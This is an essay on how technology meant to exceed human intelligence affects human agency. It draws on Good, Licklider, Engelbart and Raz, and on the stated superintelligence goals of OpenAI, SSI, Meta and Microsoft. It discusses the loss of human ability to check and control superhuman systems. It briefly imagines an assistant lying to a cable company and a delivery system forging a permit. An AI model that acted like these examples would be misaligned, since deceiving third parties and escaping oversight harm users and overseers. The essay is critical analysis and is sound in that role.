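# Technology Built to Exceed Human Intelligence, and Its Effects on Human Agency

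## What superhuman technology and human agency mean

Superhuman technology does some task better than any person can. Most of it is old and uncontroversial, such as cranes and pocket calculators. A newer aim is to build machines that exceed people at thinking in general, and several of the largest AI companies now state this aim openly. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost all intellectual tasks. A program that only plays the board game Go, and plays it better than the best players, is superhuman in that domain but is not a superintelligence.

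Human agency is the capacity to set one's own goals, judge how to pursue them, act on that judgment and change course. Tools have mostly expanded it. A machine that judges better than its user might expand it further, or might leave the user with little to do except agree. The outcome depends a good deal on which decisions the user hands over and whether the user could take them back.

### Good's argument about the last invention

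The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
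4. Its successor can do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is plausible. People designed the first machine, so a better designer than people should be able to design a better machine, unless the first is already as good as a machine can be.

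Good had doubts about the first step. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that people might have to settle for machines that were superb at retrieving information and wrote uninspired poetry very fast. He thought there was probably no such ceiling. His dates were badly wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. The missed dates show that he underestimated the difficulty, but they don't undermine his argument, because none of its steps depends on a date.

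The fourth step is more open to attack. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it doesn't follow from the other premises alone. Suppose a first redesign raises a machine's ability from 100 to 110 on some scale, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Ability then approaches 120 but never passes it. If each redesign adds ten percent instead, ability doubles about every seven redesigns. Good's argument doesn't establish which pattern holds. In a footnote to the 1962 essay, he suggested that ability might level off because a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, much as firms and countries can grow too large. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. But Good used "explosive" to mean only progress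 far faster than any science had yet seen, so a rise that levels off could still qualify if it levels off high enough.

A machine might also decline to build its own replacement. Good took this objection from a science fiction story and answered that the machine could instead improve itself bit by bit.

The last step depends entirely on the machine being docile, and the first four steps give no reason to expect that it would be. Good borrowed another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million Keyneses. But he added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. His proviso is also odd, because it requires the machine to tell people how to control it. Their control would then rest on advice that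 they could not have worked out for themselves and might have no independent way to check.

### Augmentation as the older goal

Until such a machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together. He quoted a colleague's remark from 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". Other researchers of the time made this partnership their goal. The goal, since called augmentation, is to build machines that extend what a person can do but leave the thinking and deciding to the person.

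The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider came to the idea of human-computer partnership, described in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by keeping a record of his own working hours. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was more embarrassed to find that clerical convenience had largely decided which problems he took up. A machine that did the plotting and searching would therefore save him time and also increase his agency, by letting him choose problems for better reasons.

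Licklider therefore proposed that people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work in between. He contrasted this with large automated systems in which the remaining staff did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. Those staff, he observed, were there more to help the system than to be helped by it. The distinction is still useful because it means that a process does not count as augmentation just because a person is involved.

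Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about fifteen years of partnership, though he said it could be ten or five hundred.

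In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it to suit his particular needs, and derive solutions. His example is an architect who works at a three-foot screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches a building into a hillside, moves it five feet, and asks whether the windows will dazzle drivers on the road above. The clerk calculates that one of them will, between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

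The four means Engelbart listed by which people extend their native abilities were artifacts, including computers, language, methodology and training. He wanted to improve the whole system, a trained person together with the other three. On that view, a better machine paired with a less capable person may be no improvement, whereas for Good's purposes the person's ability no longer matters once the machine is good enough.

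### One task, most tasks, and situations nobody planned for

The effect of a technology on its user's agency depends more on the breadth of its abilities than on whether it can outperform a person at something, since a calculator, Engelbart's clerk and a superintelligence can all do that. A tool that is better at a single task leaves its user to decide when the task is worth doing, and to notice from related knowledge when the answer is absurd. Someone who types a restaurant bill into a calculator and gets 4,000 dollars knows they made a typing mistake. Users of a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks may still spot errors, but they lose much of the advantage of knowing more than the system about related subjects.

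Resourcefulness is a different quality, the ability to find means to an end in situations that nobody planned for. Good mentioned in passing that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, and the computers of his day had almost none of that ability. Licklider explained that a programmer had to foresee every alternative, and when an unforeseen one arose, the whole process stopped until someone extended the program. He assigned these rare cases to people, and pointed out that although each is very improbable, the chance that one of them will occur is often far too high to ignore.

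When the only bridge on a delivery route is shut, an ordinary route-planning program, however good, finds no route. A resourceful system might book a ferry or call the customer to offer delivery on Thursday, but it might also forge a permit to cross the bridge. Its resourcefulness makes it useful when the plan fails, but can also lead it to do things its owner didn't think to forbid. Broad ability doesn't guarantee resourcefulness, since a system could outscore experts on every written exam and still stall at a form with a missing box, and animals such as foxes are resourceful without that breadth. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have both, so it could handle rare cases as well as routine ones. In Licklider's scheme, that would leave people to set the goals and judge the results.

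### Agency, autonomy and ways of relying on a machine

Goals and judging are close to what philosophers call autonomy, which is being guided by one's own reasons and values, without manipulation or domination. Agency and autonomy usually occur together, but a person can have much of one and little of the other. A man whom a cult has persuaded to give away his savings may do so with great energy and skill, and he then has plenty of agency but little autonomy. A prisoner with a clear head and settled convictions is closer to the opposite.

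The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines the terms slightly differently. It treats autonomy as a capacity for self-rule with two components, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency, used more narrowly here, means the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. These definitions show how a machine could affect autonomy without giving orders, by changing how well people understand and plan.

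People rely on machines in several ways that are easily confused. Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid while remaining responsible for the result and checking it. For example, a shopper who writes a list doesn't have to remember every item but still decides what to buy. Bengio and colleagues instead define cognitive offloading as delegation that reduces a person's engagement and therefore their ability to act autonomously. This definition assumes harm, so it would count even a shopping list as slightly harmful. It seems better to leave harm out of the definition and investigate whether it occurs.

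A person defers when they follow another's judgment because they believe it is better than their own. If a pharmacist warns a customer against taking two medicines together, the customer usually puts one back without asking how they interact. This is reasonable because the customer knows that the pharmacist is trained and could lose their licence over bad advice.

Researchers who study people reasoning with chatbots use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. From the outside, this can look the same as what the pharmacist's customer does. For example, a tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit, reads "yes", and gives up without thinking it over or reading the lease. The chatbot may well have been right, but unlike the pharmacist's customer, the tenant had no particular grounds for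 trust and could easily have checked the answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes surrender more likely, and it affects careful people too.

Deskilling is the gradual loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. For example, a driver whose car has parked itself for five years can no longer back into a tight space. Offloading, deference and surrender can all lead to deskilling because they reduce practice.

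Losing a skill does not always mean losing agency. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining access to GPS. They count this as deskilling but deny that it makes the person less empowered. In their account, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions are out of line with their values. A sailor who gains GPS knows her position more accurately, still wants to reach the same harbour, and is more likely to get there.

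The example works partly because of how GPS is used. It reports the ship's position and leaves the choice of destination to the sailor. Its mistakes also tend to show, since she can see whether a coastline appears where it should. But if the signal fails in mid-ocean, losing the old skill starts to matter, because it was her backup and her way of checking the instrument. Sharma and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that deskilling disempowers people when the lost skill was integral to seeing accurately, sensing what they value, or acting on it.

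They also describe the opposite case. Someone cares about a forest that a developer wants to clear, has no time to write to the authorities, and asks an AI to draft the public comment. The draft misstates the person's position but is submitted anyway. The person can still write a good letter, but this comment did not express what they value. Counting lost skills would therefore miss this loss, while including one for the sailor, who had hardly lost anything.

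The evidence on how often these things happen is still thin. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort, and those with favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. The effect of effort is more worrying, because someone who leaves an error to save a few clicks is not deferring to better judgement. In another study, which bears more on authenticity than on skill, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and afterwards in their own views.

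Other results in the review are weaker evidence. A study of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical thinking, but the participants rated themselves, and people who already dislike checking things may use AI more often. OpenAI's own figures suggest that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, show heightened emotional attachment to it. Some studies associate heavy use of companion chatbots with loneliness, while others find that the chatbots relieve it.

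Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people working with AI, little access to real conversations, and very few studies that follow users for long. They call the idea that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a society-wide one highly speculative. In one such scenario, gradual disempowerment, humanity loses influence step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. The remedies they list include "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too heavily on an AI, and designs that make users think slowly before they accept a suggestion. Both are difficult to apply because people delegate for convenience, and a rule that forces them to do the work themselves removes that convenience.

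### When it makes sense to follow a better judge

Deference is the hardest of these to assess, because it can be entirely reasonable and the person who defers may still decide nothing. Philosophers have long studied this problem in relation to governments. Robert Paul Wolff argued that authority and moral autonomy are incompatible, because to obey is to do what someone tells you because they tell you to, and an autonomous person cannot accept that as a reason. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) compares Wolff's position with the best-known reply to it.

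The reply comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) what could ever justify subjecting one's will to another's. He answers that authority must serve the people under it. *The Service Conception*, an article on his theory, states the two conditions that matter most here. The normal justification thesis requires that a person conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intends to be guided by the authority than if she does not. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, it be better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.

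A climber with a mountain guide illustrates the first condition. Before she hired the guide, she already had reasons to reach the summit and to come home alive. If she will act on those reasons better by roping up when the guide tells her to than by reading the snow herself, the guide's instructions have authority for her. Raz adds that such an instruction pre-empts her own weighing of the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes it as giving her a reason to do the thing and a second reason not to act on the considerations for and against it. If she followed only the instructions she agreed with, she would lose the benefit of the guide's knowledge whenever it differed from her own. Pre-emption can also have limits. A manager can settle what an employee does at work, but the objection that a task is dangerous or immoral still counts.

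Some philosophers agree that authority should help people act on their reasons but reject the claim that people should set aside their own judgment. *Against Deference to Authority* proposes replacing deference with habits of obedience that would vary from person to person. Much everyday reliance on machines does look more like habit than a decision to defer, since few drivers, for example, ever decided to let their navigation app guide them.

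Raz was writing about law, whereas an AI model that offers advice has no claim to obedience. The model is closer to what philosophers call a theoretical authority, such as a doctor whose diagnosis gives people a reason to believe something, than to a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. The difference is smaller when the advice is about what to do, such as "take the second job offer", and Raz's conditions still apply fairly well.

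Under the normal justification thesis, a superhuman adviser has to help a person with the reasons that apply to that person, so a brilliant system that quietly served its maker's sales targets would fail. This is Good's docility proviso seen from the user's side. The person also needs some way to tell that the adviser meets this condition. That is easy for weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day, but harder for career advice, because nobody can also live the career they turned down and compare.

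Suppose, however, that a machine did pass, and that people could see that it did. The thesis normally gives different answers for different people. A pharmacologist, for example, has less reason than her neighbour to take a pharmacist's word. A superintelligence that served its users faithfully would erode those differences, and in one field after another even experts would act better on their own reasons by following it. The independence condition would then be almost the only limit on deference. It would not weaken as the machine improved, because it does not concern accuracy. Choosing a spouse is the obvious example of a decision it protects. Most people would refuse to let even a matchmaker with a flawless record choose for them, and their refusal would not come from misjudging that record.

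How much a person loses by following a machine that judges better depends on the case. The sailor with GPS loses almost nothing. A person who can no longer tell when the machine is wrong has lost the ability to change course, even if the machine is seldom wrong. Someone who let a machine choose their spouse would lose something even if it never erred. The independence condition does not settle which other decisions are like choosing a spouse, and people disagree about this, since some would gladly let a machine pick their career.

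## Companies that make superintelligence their goal

OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Microsoft have announced they are trying to build superintelligence, or some version of it. They have also published promises about what people will still decide once it exists. These promises differ by company, and OpenAI's have changed a good deal since 2018.

### OpenAI's goal since 2015

When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit laboratory, it wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", a view similar to Licklider's and Engelbart's. But in its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and undertook to build it or help others do so. A system this autonomous may serve people very well, but it doesn't obviously extend anyone's will.

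This definition sets a lower bar than superintelligence because it covers only most paid work. It leaves out, for example, a parent's judgment about a shy child. OpenAI also wrote that its primary duty was to humanity and that it would avoid uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter contains nothing about how people would direct the finished systems.

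In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* that the company now knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word", a phrase he did not define. He called such systems tools and expected them to speed up science far beyond what people could manage alone. He relied on gradual release to give society time to adapt. In December, he wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company was almost certain to build superintelligence within ten years.

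In April 2026, Altman described two possible futures in *Our principles* (2026), one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which control is decentralised among people. He preferred the second, and wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. But *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) found that the new text left out the charter's promise to stop and help a rival. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise still binds the company.

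OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the mission in the company's latest American tax filing drops the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, thinks it shows that profit now ranks above safety. OpenAI said it had changed the words to serve the same goal. The wording of a tax filing is weak evidence of how the company's engineers work. Ebrahim's better point is that outsiders will find it hard to hold a board to a commitment that its mission no longer contains.

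OpenAI gave its fullest account of the human role in June 2026, in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Altman and Pachocki set three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. People would set direction, weigh tradeoffs and bring values to the work, and a key long-term role would be "deciding what is worth doing".

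On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control by building it. So the company still wants to surpass people, but it now treats the size of the gap as a question for society. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about.

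### Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Microsoft

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024 (Hetzner, 2024). The company has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". On its website, SSI describes safety and capability as technical problems to solve together, and plans to advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The website does not define what the system is meant to surpass or mention who will direct it. "Safe" could mean that the system obeys its maker, obeys its user, answers to a government, or merely hurts nobody. These outcomes would affect human agency very differently, and treating safety as a purely technical problem does not settle which one to aim for.

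SSI's goal has stayed the same. Sutskever (2025) restated it when he became chief executive and brushed off rumoured buyers. In October 2026, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* quoted the same sentence about one goal and one product. By then, investors had reportedly put in 8 billion dollars. SSI had also promised that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure, but that promise may be harder to keep. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever in August 2026 for progress towards a product.

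Meta, the owner of Facebook, aims to put individual users in charge of superintelligence. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, promising everyone a superintelligence of their own. He wrote that it would help people achieve their goals, be better friends and become the people they aspire to be. PPC Land's *Meta CEO unveils personal superintelligence vision for everyone* (2025) reported that he contrasted this with building superintelligence to automate work centrally.

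Zuckerberg repeated that promise in a much longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He expected people to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years. He wanted them to use it mainly for invention, and argued that a balance of power between many users would keep it safe. In September he presented an assistant called Muse and told his audience that personal superintelligence was "now within reach". According to The Indian Express' *Zuckerberg unveils Muse's path to personal superintelligence and a new keychain device* (2026), his examples included finding a replacement for a mother-in-law's broken china and getting 85 dollars off a cable bill. Both tasks are useful, but a patient person could have done them.

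Microsoft has the narrowest target. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, described superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) instead called for systems that work on particular problems, tend to stay within one domain, have limited autonomy and remain subordinate to people. He was also the frankest about the difficulty, saying that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that a system stays safe as it keeps getting smarter.

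### What the aim changes compared with earlier tools

The aim of building technology that outperforms people at nearly everything brings six changes. Older tools, namely the calculator, the chess engine and the autopilot, already show a few of them in part.

Once a system surpasses human ability at a task, human answers can no longer be the standard for training and checking it. Engineers can test a calculator because they know that 17 times 23 is 391. Chess engines surpassed human players long ago, and a grandmaster who dislikes an engine's move is usually wrong. But the rules of chess still determine who won, and an aircraft's crew can check the autopilot against the altimeter and the runway. The problem is more serious for tasks without such an independent check. If a system drafts a pension reform that it assesses as fair to people not yet born, a human rater who can't follow the reasoning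 can rate only how convincing it sounds.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI proposed using AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models. This could work for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as solving a sudoku. For other tasks, people would have to trust one model's judgment of another. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

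When a machine outperforms people at one task, they can still be better judges of related matters. A pilot whose autopilot holds altitude perfectly still decides to divert to the nearest airport when a passenger has a heart attack. A chess coach with an engine on her laptop can see that her pupil is close to tears and needs an easier game. A superintelligence would, by definition, outdo them at almost all of this as well. The exceptions could matter a great deal, but none of the four companies has listed the tasks at which it expects people to stay ahead. Meta's promise to help users be better friends extends well into private life, which OpenAI's 2018 definition did not cover.

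The range of means a system can choose from has also widened. A calculator chooses none, and a chess engine can surprise a grandmaster only with a legal move. Autopilots have surprised pilots by changing mode without their noticing, but an engineer can trace the surprise to a rule that somebody wrote. Infobae's *Mark Zuckerberg aseguró que "empoderar a las personas con IA* (2026) reports that Muse can operate any application on a user's Mac with permission and will have its own email address. The customer with the cheaper cable bill presumably cared about the price rather than the negotiation, but if an assistant won such a discount by falsely claiming that the customer had lost their job, most customers would want to know. Altman conceded that the behaviour of advanced AI will become increasingly hard to predict.

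Designing AI is one of the tasks at which superintelligence would surpass people, and Good's argument about the last invention depends on this step. Engineers have used computers to lay out chips for decades, but the engineers still decide what counts as a better chip. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to take on a growing share of the research itself. When an autopilot malfunctions, its designers can look for the fault in its specification, but after several rounds of design led by AI, there may be no one who has ever understood the specification.

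Suleyman concluded that people would have to keep containing and aligning such a system forever. (A system is aligned if it does what people intend.) Altman and Pachocki use almost the same facts to argue for automation. They point out that alignment is a hard research problem and that researchers will need AI's help to solve it fast enough. Both arguments seem right, which is uncomfortable, because following Altman and Pachocki means trusting systems that Suleyman says people can't yet contain.

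Reliance, once a side effect, becomes what the company sells. Children who use calculators may get worse at mental arithmetic, but the manufacturer gains nothing if they do. Chess players train with engines but have to compete without them. The closest precedent is autopilot, which airlines buy so that crews can leave much of the flying to it, but airlines also pay for simulator sessions to keep crews in practice. Zuckerberg expects billions of people to use Muse to accomplish their goals. The service will stay largely free, and Meta may take a small cut of transactions, according to NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026). Meta would then earn more as users handed more of their purchases over to Muse.

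The reliance can still be harmless, since people lose nothing important when an AI argues with the cable company for them. But the seller has little commercial reason to notice when a user has delegated too much. Suleyman wants Microsoft's AI companions to push back when that is in the user's interest, a good aim that will sometimes require them to tell a customer to use the product less.

Finally, a few companies have so far mostly set the pace of development, though superintelligence would affect the jobs and safety of people who never used it. People outside the companies have more say over other technologies. A shopkeeper can refuse to buy a calculator, chess federations rule on whether players may consult engines, and aviation authorities must certify an autopilot before airlines can carry passengers on it. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models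 to work on safety and security. It said it did so without knowing whether its competitors held to similar standards. The pause may well have been responsible, but nobody outside the company had a vote on it or would have had one on a decision to continue.

OpenAI does ask for public debate. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offered ideas about sharing prosperity for others to refine or reject through the democratic process. But the company introduced them with the phrase "As we move toward superintelligence", which presented the move as already under way and left the public to debate how to live with it. The proposal of November 2026 goes further by making the height of the ceiling a public question, though it doesn't say who would enforce the answer.

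### Whether people can keep choosing the ends

OpenAI's promise that people will keep deciding what is worth doing assumes that choosing goals can be separated from judging means, facts and consequences. It can to some extent, since a machine's knowledge of mountains and beaches doesn't determine which a family would rather visit. Raz's independence condition could also give people good reason to keep choosing their own goals even if a machine would choose more wisely.

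But most things people call ends are means to something else. Suppose a woman decides to learn Portuguese because she wants to move to Lisbon, and wants to move there because she thinks she would be less lonely. A machine that can predict better than she can whether people like her end up less lonely abroad could be used to advise her on whether to move, and therefore on whether to learn Portuguese. Its better judgment of means applies to every goal that serves a further one, leaving only wishes like not being lonely, which she never really decided to have. If those are the only ends left to her, OpenAI has promised her rather little.

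People also find out what they want by learning what it would take to get it. A town might have to choose between building a flood wall and moving its lowest streets uphill. The residents choose the goal by voting, but much of the judgment takes place before they meet, when a machine estimates the risk of flooding, designs and prices both schemes, and describes what life on the hill would be like. If it leaves out a third scheme, nobody at the meeting will know. If it makes life on the hill sound slightly better than it would be, the vote may go the other way, even though everyone votes sincerely and by their own values.

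The best reply is that politicians have always made decisions that depend on facts they can't judge themselves. A health minister who knows no virology still decides whether to fund a vaccine. She can do this because she has several advisers who disagree with one another and whose reputations suffer when they are wrong, and because opposition parties and journalists look for their mistakes. So people can still judge which ends to pursue when the facts come from elsewhere, provided the sources are independent and somebody can expose a bad one. But five AI assistants trained by similar methods on similar text might share the same blind spot. Even five independent ones would be of limited use to a minister who couldn't understand why they disagreed.

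Altman and Pachocki did not address this problem. They wrote that weighing tradeoffs and applying judgment would become more important as AI improves, but they gave no reason why a system that surpasses people at nearly everything should be worse than people at weighing tradeoffs. OpenAI came much closer to admitting the difficulty in its later proposal, which said that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Such an AI would pursue exactly the ends that people had given it. If people still could not control it, then choosing the ends is not enough for control, and the promise made in June depends on something like the limit proposed in November.

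### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft would limit the number of tasks at which a system exceeds people, whereas OpenAI would limit how far it exceeds them. A system that was superhuman only at diagnosis would leave doctors and patients as the better judges of everything else, including whether a treatment is worth its side effects. It would have few means of acting and would not design its successor. Suleyman offers Microsoft's own diagnostic system as an early example. Calling such a system a superintelligence stretches the word, but its narrowness is an advantage. However far a chess engine surpasses people, it does not threaten their control of anything outside the game.

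Suleyman's own plans go beyond these boundaries. The first application he describes is an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which is too broad to count as a domain. His hopes for energy include new materials, better batteries, electricity grids, supply chains and fusion. Even if each system were narrow, a person with thirty of them on her phone would be about as outmatched as a person with one general system, though she would still have to decide which one to ask.

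Competition is the other weakness, as Suleyman acknowledges. He writes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that keeps its systems narrow could lose to one that doesn't. He also promises an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box", but writes in the same essay that nobody knows how to guarantee safety. *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), a shorter announcement from the same day, defines humanist superintelligence as AI designed to remain controllable, but designing for control doesn't guarantee it. Still, outsiders can partly check whether a system is narrow by looking at what it can do and which tools it can access. OpenAI's limit, by contrast, needs an agreed measure of how smart a model is. The company suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, along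 with other evaluations.

### Who gains power from talk of superintelligence

Some critics think the goal matters less than how companies benefit from talking about it. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires enormous investment, light regulation and few people making the decisions. He says this also distracts the public from what AI already does to people, such as warehouse workers who follow routes set by a handheld device and poorly paid moderators who look at images of abuse so that a filter can learn to recognise them. He also distrusts predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers have been promising it within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century, and he thinks the promise survives because a date that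 close attracts money while still delaying accountability.

His best evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He returned and board members resigned. The non-profit board existed to put the mission above investors' interests, but it lost the first time it tried to overrule the chief executive. Altman later called the affair a big failure of governance and included himself among those responsible.

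Other parts of the critique hold up less well. O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025 of "imaginary future minds", but within a year AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and it is now hard to call the subject a distraction. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) cites the result among the reasons for the new alarm. The argument about motives is hard to test, because a person who sincerely fears superintelligence and a person who finds the fear useful would write much the same essay. Landymore mocked Altman's call for limits, joking that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about the pace. The call might refute O'Sullivan or support him, depending on whether the limits ever stop OpenAI from doing something it wants to do.

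O'Sullivan's remarks on vocabulary are more convincing. He observes that "artificial intelligence" gave way to "artificial general intelligence" and then to "superintelligence", as if each were simply the next step. In September 2026 President Trump announced that the American government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in its documents, as Infobae reported. If the word covers a program that sorts tax forms, a law to limit superintelligence becomes much harder to write. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, broadens the word in a different way. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he maintains that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, and that treating AI as separate from people makes it dangerous and unproductive.

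The companies respond to the charge of concentrated power by saying they intend to give the technology to everyone. Zuckerberg criticizes the concentration of power about as strongly as O'Sullivan does, and writes that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has never led to a safe outcome. He concludes that Meta should build superintelligence and distribute it widely, and he has rejected rivals' calls to slow down, according to WAM's *Meta bets on AI agents, wearable devices* (2026). Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America, which saved people from hauling water and washing clothes by hand.

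Access does spread one kind of power. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer gains a lot from an assistant that can read a lease. But using a technology doesn't give people control over it, just as getting electricity in the 1920s let a farmer run a pump but gave him no say over the power station. A person with Muse decides which trip to book, while Meta decides how to train the model, what it refuses to do, what it costs and whether it continues to exist. Meta plans an encrypted version to which only the user holds the key, which would protect people's data from Meta but give them no control over the model. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, NDTV Profit reported, so what a personal agent can do also depends on other large companies. A company that let people download the model itself would give them more power, because it couldn't take the model back, but people with bad intentions could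 download it too.

Zuckerberg's balance of power also works only where defence can keep up with attack. Altman cites models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. One person could release it, and millions of well-equipped neighbours would help only if somebody had already prepared countermeasures. This is a fair reason to restrict some uses, and Altman writes that he can imagine periods in which OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". OpenAI would make that decision itself. He promises that the company will be open about when, how and why its principles change, but this would not give people outside it a say in the changes.

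## Go and chess since machines surpassed the best players

Professional chess and Go players have worked for years with machines that play better than they do. Chess engines surpassed the best players over roughly a decade, starting in the late 1990s. Go programs did so in about a year. Archives hold most professional Go games from before and after that change, so researchers can compare the two periods move by move.

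### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to enclose more territory than the other. A player removes a group of the opponent's stones from the board by surrounding it completely. The game has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. Before AlphaGo, professionals relying on intuition and experience easily beat every program.

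In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against the world champion Lee Sedol. Lee and other experts expected him to win all five, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), but he lost 4–1. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 broke with long-standing convention. The program had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

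Later programs greatly widened the gap between machines and people. Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human player has exceeded a rating of 3,900 on the Elo scale, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The usual Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two ratings, and by that formula a player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

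Lee retired in 2019 because he could not beat AI players, according to a Yonhap news agency headline from that year listed in the *‘AlphaGo’ directory*. In a later account, in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), he said that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. He used to inspire fans by advancing the techniques of the game, and that reason for playing was gone.

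Lee was still free to play, and could still play superbly, but he had lost a goal because a machine had reached it first. Other players stayed, so they evidently had other goals, and Beheim describes the programs as a boon to the game's popularity.

### Whether professionals play better

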